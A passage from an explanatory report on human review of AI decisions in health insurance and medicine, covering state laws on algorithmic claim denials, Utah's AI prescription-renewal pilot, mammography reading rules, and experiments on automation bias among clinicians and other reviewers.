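Three other states have focused on limiting the software. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, resembles California's. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, says that AI may not be the sole basis for a denial. Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy on paper, since an insurer could argue that a doctor's click means the software was not the sole basis. Texas's wording could cover much more, but regulators will have to decide whether software partly makes a decision when its prediction causes the review to happen earlier.

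Specialty matching was the most disputed part of the California bill. Three insurance associations, including America's Health Insurance Plans, objected to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill would require reviewers to come from the same or a similar specialty as the doctor requesting the care. They argued that this would add costs without much benefit, because existing law already required a competent reviewer and let patients take disputes to an independent medical review. The final law kept the competence standard but did not require matching specialties.

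That was a reasonable choice for simple claims. Any doctor who read van Terheyden's file could have seen why he needed a vitamin D test. Specialty matters more when mistakes are hard to see, such as in judging whether a stroke patient will regain more movement with intensive therapy. But requiring the reviewer to share the requesting doctor's specialty can pick the wrong specialist. If a surgeon requests a month of rehabilitation after an operation, a rehabilitation physician will probably know more about that care than another surgeon would. A better rule would require a reviewer who specializes in the disputed treatment, but only for complicated or expensive care.

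Stricter qualifications, such as requiring a specialist, would not have helped at Cigna, where the doctors didn't open the files and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

Incentives are the hardest of the four to regulate, because every medical director works for a company that saves money when it denies care. The law cannot make an insurer's employee fully independent, but it could ban targets tied to an algorithm's prediction and protect staff who override the algorithm. WISeR's clinicians may be well qualified and conscientious, but they also work for companies that lose income if they approve too much.

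### The insurers' case

Insurers have good reasons for using software. Nursing homes long made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and some billed Medicare for care that patients did not need or even receive. NaviHealth's founder, Tom Scully, told STAT that the company rooted out this waste. Brian Moore, a physician at the hospital group Atrium Health, complained to STAT about how much insurers' medical decisions varied. Predictions based on millions of patients could also make those decisions more consistent, but if the software underestimates how long people who live alone need to recover, it will do so for all of them.

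Muney said that manually reviewing every PXDX denial would require hiring many more doctors and add to the cost of medicine. At five minutes a claim, reviewing the 300,000 denials would have taken about 25,000 hours over two months, or roughly 70 doctors working full time. That is a serious expense for claims worth a few hundred dollars each.

The argument is weaker for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, where a single decision can cost a patient thousands of dollars. Insurers made nearly 50 million of these determinations in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests, according to figures that Potter, an industry critic, collected from other sources. If a doctor spent 30 minutes on each denial, the work would take about 800 full-time doctors nationwide. The real number would be higher, because doctors also review cases they end up approving, but it would still be manageable for an industry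 that covers more than 30 million people.

Insurers could save much of the remaining time by using AI only to approve requests and sending doctors the cases it could not approve. A wrong approval may waste money or expose a patient to an unnecessary procedure, but it does not leave a sick person without care. This seems the best use of the technology, and laws like California's allow it.

An AI tool that can only approve requests can still affect which ones are denied. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority's staff, warns that reviewers may feel pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations even when insurers use it solely to approve requests. A doctor may well take the tool's failure to approve a request as a sign that the request is flawed. Insurers also have a financial reason to make the tool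 strict. When CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals", the company found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that CVS thought should be denied.

The report also found that the share of prior authorization requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, denied rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. In one test of an automated model, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. According to minutes of an internal meeting, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

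That explanation could be correct, since a tool that finds relevant facts in a long record would help a careful doctor. But the numbers would be the same if the tool highlighted only reasons for denial, or if hurried doctors accepted whatever it highlighted. UnitedHealthcare could have tested these explanations by asking independent doctors to judge the extra denials without knowing what the tool had found.

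### What successful appeals reveal

Critics often point to how many denials are overturned on appeal. Potter's figures for 2023 show that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials, and insurers or outside reviewers overturned more than 80% of those. The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients challenged were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from that alleged reversal rate.

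These figures are worrying, but they don't measure how often reviewers were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when their case is strong, so appealed denials are probably wrong more often than the rest. A treating doctor may also send missing records with the appeal, so the first decision may have been sensible given the evidence available. And an insurer may give in on a small claim because fighting it would cost more than paying it.

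If 12% of denials are appealed and 80% of those are overturned, about 10% of all denials are reversed. Nobody knows how many of the 88% that went unchallenged were also wrong. Assuming every appeal reached the right result, the error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of them were wrong, to about 98%, if all of them were.

Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home soon after the 15 days its algorithm had predicted. She still needed a mechanical lift to move, and her family faced a bill of almost $40,000. She lost her first appeal to the insurer and her second to an outside review organization before a federal judge ordered full payment, according to Ross and Herman. The independent review did not correct the denial, and if she had given up after that appeal, the denial would have been counted as correct.

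Insurers can also influence who appeals. Cigna expected only 5% of people to contest a PXDX denial. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to correct bad denials before patients had to fight them, or to correct only those that patients were likely to contest. The reversal rate would fall in both cases, but in the second, patients who don't appeal would be no better off.

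Regulators could get a much better measure by randomly sampling denials, including those that nobody appealed, and giving the original records to doctors who do not work for the insurer. About 400 cases would be enough to estimate an insurer's error rate to within five percentage points. The doctors should also check a sample of approvals, since a reviewer who approved every request would never lose an appeal.

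## Who may sign off on an AI's diagnosis or prescription

A signature can put a diagnosis on a patient's record or release a drug from a pharmacy. The law usually lets only people with a particular licence sign, but a licensed person may sign without being able to judge the result, or without trying to, as Cigna's doctors did. Someone without a medical degree can also sometimes judge a result as well as a doctor does.

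### Who reads a mammogram

Breast screening provides unusually good evidence on this question. A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman with no symptoms, and the reader decides whether to call her back for more tests. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two people read every mammogram. This double reading is standard in Europe, where it finds more cancers while keeping recalls low, according to *Trained Radiographers May Be a Solution for the Radiologist Shortage*, published by the Radiological Society of North America. In the United States, one person usually reads each mammogram, and federal rules require that person to be a licensed physician with specific training and a minimum number of readings.

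Britain is less strict about requiring a medical degree. It is short of radiologists, the doctors who specialise in medical images, so the NHS also trains radiographers to read mammograms. Radiographers take the X-rays and don't need a medical degree. A 2015 review, *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography*, reports that some British units pair two radiographers and send a radiologist only the mammograms they disagree about. In those units, a woman can be told her mammogram is normal without a doctor having looked at it.

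British readers from both professions have to take the same test twice a year. They rate 60 difficult cases for signs of cancer, according to The Hospitalist.

*Performance of radiologists and radiographers in double reading mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) compared the two professions on real patients, using all 1,404,395 screening mammograms that 224 radiologists and 177 radiographers read in England between April 2015 and March 2016. The results cover the first of the two readings.

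| | Radiologists | Radiographers | Up to 5 years' experience | Over 10 years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 7.84 | 7.53 | 7.71 | 7.75 |
| Women recalled | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 17.1% | 16.1% | 14.9% | 17.5% |

None of the differences between the professions was statistically significant, but the study can't rule out a small advantage for radiologists. The gap in detection is about three cancers per 10,000 mammograms, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the professions were equally good.

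Experience had a clearer effect, but only on false alarms. The newer readers recalled ten more women per 1,000 than the most experienced readers did, but found no more cancers.

In its press release on the study, RSNA credits the result to focused training, regular testing and experience, "rather than simply having a medical degree". That is a fair reading for this job, because mammogram readers make the same narrow decision thousands of times, and biopsies later show whether many of their recalls were right. Someone who reviews a wide range of medical problems and seldom learns the outcome would have much less chance to make up for not having a degree. The result also applies only to radiographers whom the NHS had chosen and trained for this work.

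The readers in the study examined the scans themselves, and a second person read them too, so the study did not test anyone's ability to review AI. Someone checking an AI might see its verdict first, or see only the scans it had flagged. We cannot tell from these figures whether radiographers would resist a wrong suggestion as well as radiologists do.

### Replacing one of two readers, or the only one

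In November 2026 the NHS began recruiting for EDITH, a breast screening trial in which AI replaces one of the two readers. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Faisal's *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial* (2026) explains that one specialist would check most images, with the AI as the second reader.

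At a panel on 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, proposed that AI read scans first and radiologists step in only when something looks abnormal, according to Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026). He expected major savings and said hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now if regulators allowed it.

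These plans differ in whether anyone could find a cancer that the AI misses. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 80 of them have cancer. The AI flags 1,000 scans, including 72 of the cancers. Under Katz's plan a radiologist sees only those 1,000 scans, so even a highly qualified one can find at most 72 cancers. In EDITH a specialist would still read the other 9,000 scans and might find some of the remaining eight cancers.

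Katz's plan could still be an improvement for American patients if the AI misses fewer cancers than the single radiologist it replaces. A radiologist reading alone might miss more than eight of the 80, and would have to read ten times as many scans. A hospital could find out how many cancers the AI misses only by following the women whose scans the AI had cleared and counting the cancers that appeared before their next screening.

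Some radiologists called Katz's remarks "dangerous" and "naive", according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. The article also cites a Stanford finding that AI imaging tools can make up diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed. Jack Brunner, the radiology director for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful in a speech reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. British radiologists' response to EDITH was milder. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the tool would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists. EDITH keeps a human reader for every scan, which probably made it easier to welcome.

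### Utah's plan to withdraw the doctors

Utah is testing whether doctors can gradually stop checking an AI's prescriptions. In January 2026 the state launched a one-year pilot with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal law do not normally allow this. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

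The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's software renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new drug or change a dose. The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. The original list of 192 drugs it could renew excluded controlled substances, such as opioids, but included blood thinners.

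Doctors check less as the number of patients grows:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

In phase one the doctor is a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms. From phase two onwards, the prescription goes out before the doctor reviews it, so the doctor is not even a switch. A doctor who finds a mistake can warn the patient, but the patient may already have been taking the drug for days. By phase three, most renewals will never reach a doctor, and doctors will review a sample to measure the system's error rate.

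In every phase, the software still has to escalate a request to a doctor if it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Renewals produced by the AI are labeled as such for pharmacists, who can send them back. All of these cases go to physicians licensed in Utah who work with Doctronic, so the company supplies both the AI and the people who review it.

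The agreement also separates signing from judging more openly than any other rule discussed so far. Utah promises not to discipline a Doctronic clinician who relies on the AI and serves only as a renewal's "named prescriber", without dealing with the patient. The pharmacy gets the name of a licensed person who need not have made a decision. Patients can still sue, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company is responsible in the way a signing doctor would be. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

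### What the first results show

Utah published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the rest. They thought 31% of the escalations were too cautious.

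The state also reported that in 97% of cases, at least one of two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate. The second doctor looked at renewals the first did not approve, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would get neither doctor's approval.

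The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because second doctors reviewed only the disputed cases, which could raise the rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the renewals that the first doctor approved, they would probably have questioned some of them.

Utah's other prescription pilot involves Legion, a company that renews psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before reviews become less frequent. Doctronic's agreement provides for measuring this rate but sets no pass mark.

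A pass mark that high may be unrealistic. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides officials prepared for the state's medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If doctors agree with one another only about 91% of the time, a competent doctor graded by another doctor would also fail Legion's test. Doctors might disagree less about Legion's narrower list of drugs, but a better test would count the renewals that a panel of doctors considered unsafe.

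The Department of Commerce has cited an earlier Doctronic figure of more than 99%, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). That figure appears to come from a study of 500 urgent-care visits described in the company's proposal. The AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits, but its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81%. Urgent care is a different job from renewing prescriptions, so the pilot's own 91% is more relevant.

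The AI and the doctor may also agree because both lack the same information. The reviewing doctors judged each renewal from what the AI had gathered. If that information didn't show that a patient had started fainting, the doctor could approve the renewal and the state would count the agreement as a success. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and the state's later slides list better record requirements among the pilot's improvements. Access to better records would help reviewers more than a further qualification would.

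### When is there enough evidence to stop checking?

The agreement's patient numbers are small for detecting rare dangers. If doctors found no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. If they found none in all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it could still be about 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. These estimates hold only if the doctors recognise every serious error they see. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one drug, doctors would check each drug on the list little more than once on average.

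Doctronic does not automatically leave phase one after passing 250 patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that it must first show consistent safety. After seven months, Doctronic was still in phase one, and the state had begun an independent evaluation because the first results came from Doctronic's own doctors. About three months into the pilot, an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

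Fierce Healthcare describes the next step, phase two, as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to check every case for 1,000 patients. If the sample is 10% of those patients, the difference is 900 patients, so the state should clarify the requirement before phase two begins.

Withdrawing supervision as someone proves reliable is normal in medicine. The 2015 review of radiographers suggested pairing new readers with experienced ones until programme leaders trusted the new readers' work, then testing and auditing them. Utah's slides suggest a similar idea for AI, with training that the FDA evaluates and a "digital residency" that the state monitors, followed by continuing enforcement.

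But software can change much faster than a trained reader. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it was too cautious. That might well help patients, but doctors would then have checked a more cautious system than the one that later worked without them. Mello has warned that vendors may make significant changes after approval without the same scrutiny. Utah could return to full review for a while after any change that affects which renewals the AI approves.

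Meanwhile, Utah is expanding these experiments. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state now had pilots with two more companies, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### Nurses who disagree with an alert

A nurse who sees the patient may know that the software is wrong but, unlike a named prescriber, lack the authority to overrule it. The Associated Press described such a case in March 2025. A hospital computer in Henderson, Nevada, flagged an emergency patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. The nurse, Adam Hart, realised that the patient was on dialysis and that so much fluid could be dangerous. His supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. The patient got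 a slower infusion only after a doctor intervened.

Hart was a licensed nurse with the expertise to catch the error. He still needed someone of higher standing to agree with him, and a doctor happened to be nearby.

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI and to be protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice. Hospitals answer that AI helps nurses work efficiently and eases burnout and staff shortages. They also commonly describe alerts as support for clinical judgement rather than orders. Hospitals that do treat alerts this way should have little difficulty putting the union's protection in writing.

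Giving nurses an unlimited right to override sepsis alerts would also carry risk, because sepsis can kill quickly and nurses can be wrong too. Hospitals could let a nurse pause a risky treatment immediately until a doctor can assess the patient, but require a second opinion before anyone dismisses the alert. If the alert only calls for a blood test, the nurse can usually do the test and dispute the alert later.

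### Patient safety and protecting the profession

Doctors' groups have opposed Utah's plan on safety grounds, and their members also stand to lose work. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that prescription refills are "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". The state refused the next day, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

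Everyone in these disputes has a financial interest. Radiologists and other physicians earn money from work that AI might do, Katz's hospitals would save money by using fewer radiologists, and Doctronic sells video visits with doctors for $39. Comparing their motives is therefore less useful than asking what evidence each side would accept and whether it would hold people to the same standard as software.

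The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, does fairly well on the first of these. In a letter to the board on 25 June, it argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe. It opposed renewals without a doctor's sign-off until there is independent evidence on matters such as missed problems, medication errors and unequal effects on patients. Even then, it wanted appropriate oversight by doctors. A company could, in principle, meet the evidence requirement. The college also warned that doctors may trust the AI too much, which is also a reason to doubt the 91% agreement rate.

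When the board said that refills are reserved for licensed practitioners, it was just restating the rule that Utah was testing. Its clinical reasons are stronger. It said that each refill requires a fresh assessment, because patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated or unsuitable drug for months or years. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks every patient about side effects might be safer than what many patients get now, even if it is worse than the careful assessment the board describes.

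Utah could test this by randomly assigning renewal requests to the AI or to ordinary care and comparing the harm to patients in each group. The comparison would have to include patients who run out of medicine while waiting for a doctor, because the pilot is partly meant to prevent such gaps.

Such a trial would not answer every objection. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as arriving at an answer. Even a very safe system will eventually harm someone, so accountability matters however accurate the system is. But the accountable person need not be a physician. Utah already lets nurse practitioners, pharmacists and physician assistants prescribe, and three of the 11 board members who signed the April letter are physician assistants. All of them can lose their licences for careless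 prescribing. If Utah wants a named prescriber's signature to provide the same accountability, it will have to drop the clause that protects clinicians who sign without judging the case.

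## Experiments on whether expertise helps people catch an AI's errors

A reviewer who looks carefully at every case can still miss an AI's mistake. To find out how often this happens, researchers give people AI advice with deliberate errors and count how many of the errors they correct. Some of these experiments compare beginners with experts. Others test only experts, so they can show that experts make mistakes but not whether their expertise helped.

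### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. What looked like an AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

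| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

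All three groups were about equally accurate when the AI was right, so a hospital that watched them work with a good system would see little reason to prefer the experts. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many ratings right as the beginners, but they still got more than half wrong. The moderately experienced group did barely better than the beginners.

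The top group had only five people, so another sample of experts could easily have scored higher or lower. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also points out that the AI was simulated. The radiologists thought they were seeing a new product, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong. A hospital's AI should be wrong much less often, which would give radiologists even less reason to watch for errors.

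The radiologists also did little to improve on the AI's own results. The AI classified 28 of the last 40 mammograms correctly. At the rates in the table, a very experienced radiologist would get 28 or 29 right and an inexperienced one about 25. If the AI had been wrong about only two of the 40, that very experienced radiologist would have got about 32 right, compared with the AI's 38, because the experts also changed many correct suggestions. This comparison is a little harsh on the radiologists, since two competent radiologists may choose neighbouring categories for the same image.

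### Other comparisons of beginners and experts

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a much bigger advantage for experience. They tested 20 radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Some estimates fitted the case, and others were in the wrong risk band.

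When the estimate was wrong, the share of cases in which junior residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The senior residents' share hardly changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The juniors' share fell most in cancer cases, where mistakes are most dangerous, from 92% to 48%.

The senior residents may have resisted the AI so well partly because its errors were easier to check. They read descriptions of the findings, while Dratsch's radiologists had to find them in the image. A resident who reads that a lump is obviously suspicious has good reason to reject a low risk estimate, whereas a radiologist looking at a faint shadow is much less sure of what is there. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that junior trainees and non-specialists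 agree with wrong output more often.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the breast rotation from that of the extra years, because the senior residents had both. Separating them would be useful because a hospital can arrange a rotation in a few months but cannot speed up three years of experience.

Experts also resisted an AI's errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On the scans where the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without it but only 7 of 30 with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19.

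Each level had only three readers. False alarms are also easier to catch than missed aneurysms, because a false alarm comes with a mark that shows the reader exactly where to check.

Medical training seems to help people catch an AI's errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI skin-condition tool that explained its reasoning. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians did not follow this pattern. Most of them were probably not skin specialists, so a general medical education may be enough to recognize some fluent explanations as wrong.

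That protection probably depends on having relevant knowledge. In a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health*, reported by Digital Health Insights, medical professionals judged a treatment for a fictitious disease after an AI had put patients in the wrong groups. They tended to trust the AI even when the results contradicted it. Because the disease was fictitious, they had no expertise in it and could check the AI only against the data.

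### An AI that gradually fails

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system works well at first and then breaks down. Forty-eight people listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier checks, but had edited its answers so that it was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

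Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The researchers had paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

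The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers found no effect of experience, which is some evidence against relying on seniority, but with 11 experienced doctors they could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Only 11% of the participants worked in cardiology, and doctors who listen to hearts every day might have done better.

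Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. On the last ten recordings, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected judging first to help, and Sterz and colleagues discuss it as a way to keep people from being swayed by the AI's output. With 24 people in each group, the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

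The participants' first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they could still do the task. But they gave up correct answers after the AI disagreed. By the end, their final answers were about as accurate as guessing, although anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of its answer. Their confidence in their own judgement had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. Because the AI was supposedly 96% accurate, many of them may have concluded that the mistakes were their own.

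Judging first might still work elsewhere. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), cited by Schlicker and colleagues, found that making people think before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. Judging first could also help a hospital detect a failing system, even if it doesn't help the individual doctor. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with an AI that is 90% accurate in about 26% of cases, and with one that is always wrong in 80%. A doctor handling one patient at a time may not notice the change, but someone comparing the doctors' first answers with the AI's would notice quickly. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to spot such malfunctions.

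### Years of experience and the average effect of AI

Seniority mattered less in a bigger experiment with a real AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues had 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI that estimated the probability of 15 conditions. The researchers did not plant the AI's errors. The AI's help made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. Neither years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools, nor accuracy without the AI predicted who would benefit.

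This need not contradict Dratsch and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. Yu and colleagues compared experience groups on the average effect of all the AI's predictions, most of which were good. The AI's estimate was within 20 points of the reference answer, on a 100-point scale, in about 176,000 assessments, and off by more than 80 points in only 371. In those 371, the AI's help made the radiologists' own estimates worse by nearly 17 points on average. Even if experienced radiologists were much better at resisting these large errors, their average would hardly change. Someone who rejects more bad advice may also reject more good advice, and so benefit no more from the AI overall.

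Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI were generally still more accurate with it. So a hospital would do better to test how well its reviewers read X-rays than to count their years of experience. Yu and colleagues recommend also measuring how each radiologist responds to the particular AI, using cases like those they will see at work.

Reviews published in 2026 have not settled whether expertise helps people catch an AI's errors. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, seniority made no significant difference to performance with AI at first, but junior doctors did worse once the researchers accounted for the type of scan. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which covers three-dimensional mammograms, reports no significant gain from AI help for junior or senior radiologists.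 Both reviews concern overall accuracy, which can hide large differences in how often people catch the AI's errors.

### Does it help to know about AI?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After most of their answers, participants received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether each recommendation was correct. They also scored each participant's AI background with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience.

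People with the least AI background changed their answers about 20% of the time after advice from the AI. The rate was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve is suggestive, but changing an answer is often the right thing to do, so testing whether AI knowledge helps people catch errors would require looking separately at the cases where the advice was wrong. Very few participants knew a great deal about AI, and only 25 fully answered both knowledge questions. Participants also knew almost nothing about the aircraft. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have got 2.5.

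*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested participants who knew their subject much better. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers checked a score of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the teachers could work out that the score was wrong. The fair score was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an AI had.

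When the score of 5 was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague chose new scores that were, on average, 1.38 points from the fair one, compared with 1.58 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI. Adjusting for differences between the teachers raised the effect of the AI label to 0.30 points, or 22%. When the score of 5 was too high, the label made no significant difference.

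Three-tenths of a point is a small effect on a ten-point scale, and the teachers left much of the error uncorrected whichever label they saw. But the correct score was unusually easy to work out because the teachers had a list of what was right and wrong, which few real reviewers get. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader look more competent. If that is also true outside schools, people who review insurance denials and fraud flags may miss the harsh errors, which are the ones they most need to catch.

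The extra deference to the AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their own technological skills highly. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, and years of teaching made no significant difference. Still, a school that has its most tech-confident teachers check the AI may be choosing people who trust it too readily.

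Scepticism may be more useful than confidence. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a learning module based on the grading experiment, mentions work by Beck and colleagues in which people's attitudes to AI predicted missed errors better than any demographic characteristic, and sceptics caught more errors. But an employer would also need to know how many correct outputs sceptics reject.

None of these experiments tested system expertise. Someone can understand neural networks without knowing that a particular grading program marks unusual but correct answers too harshly.

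### Training doctors to question language models

Doctors also use large language models, which can suggest a diagnosis and explain it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so most physicians who had it evidently didn't get the full benefit of its advice.

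Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, mentions a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance. It also cites recent work suggesting that the benefits may be larger when doctors receive AI-literacy training.

Training that helps doctors use an AI's advice may not help them reject its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians, all trained in AI. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the half who got error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the half whose recommendations included mistakes. The trial shows that trained physicians still follow wrong advice. It cannot show whether the training helped, because it included no untrained physicians, who might have done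 even worse.

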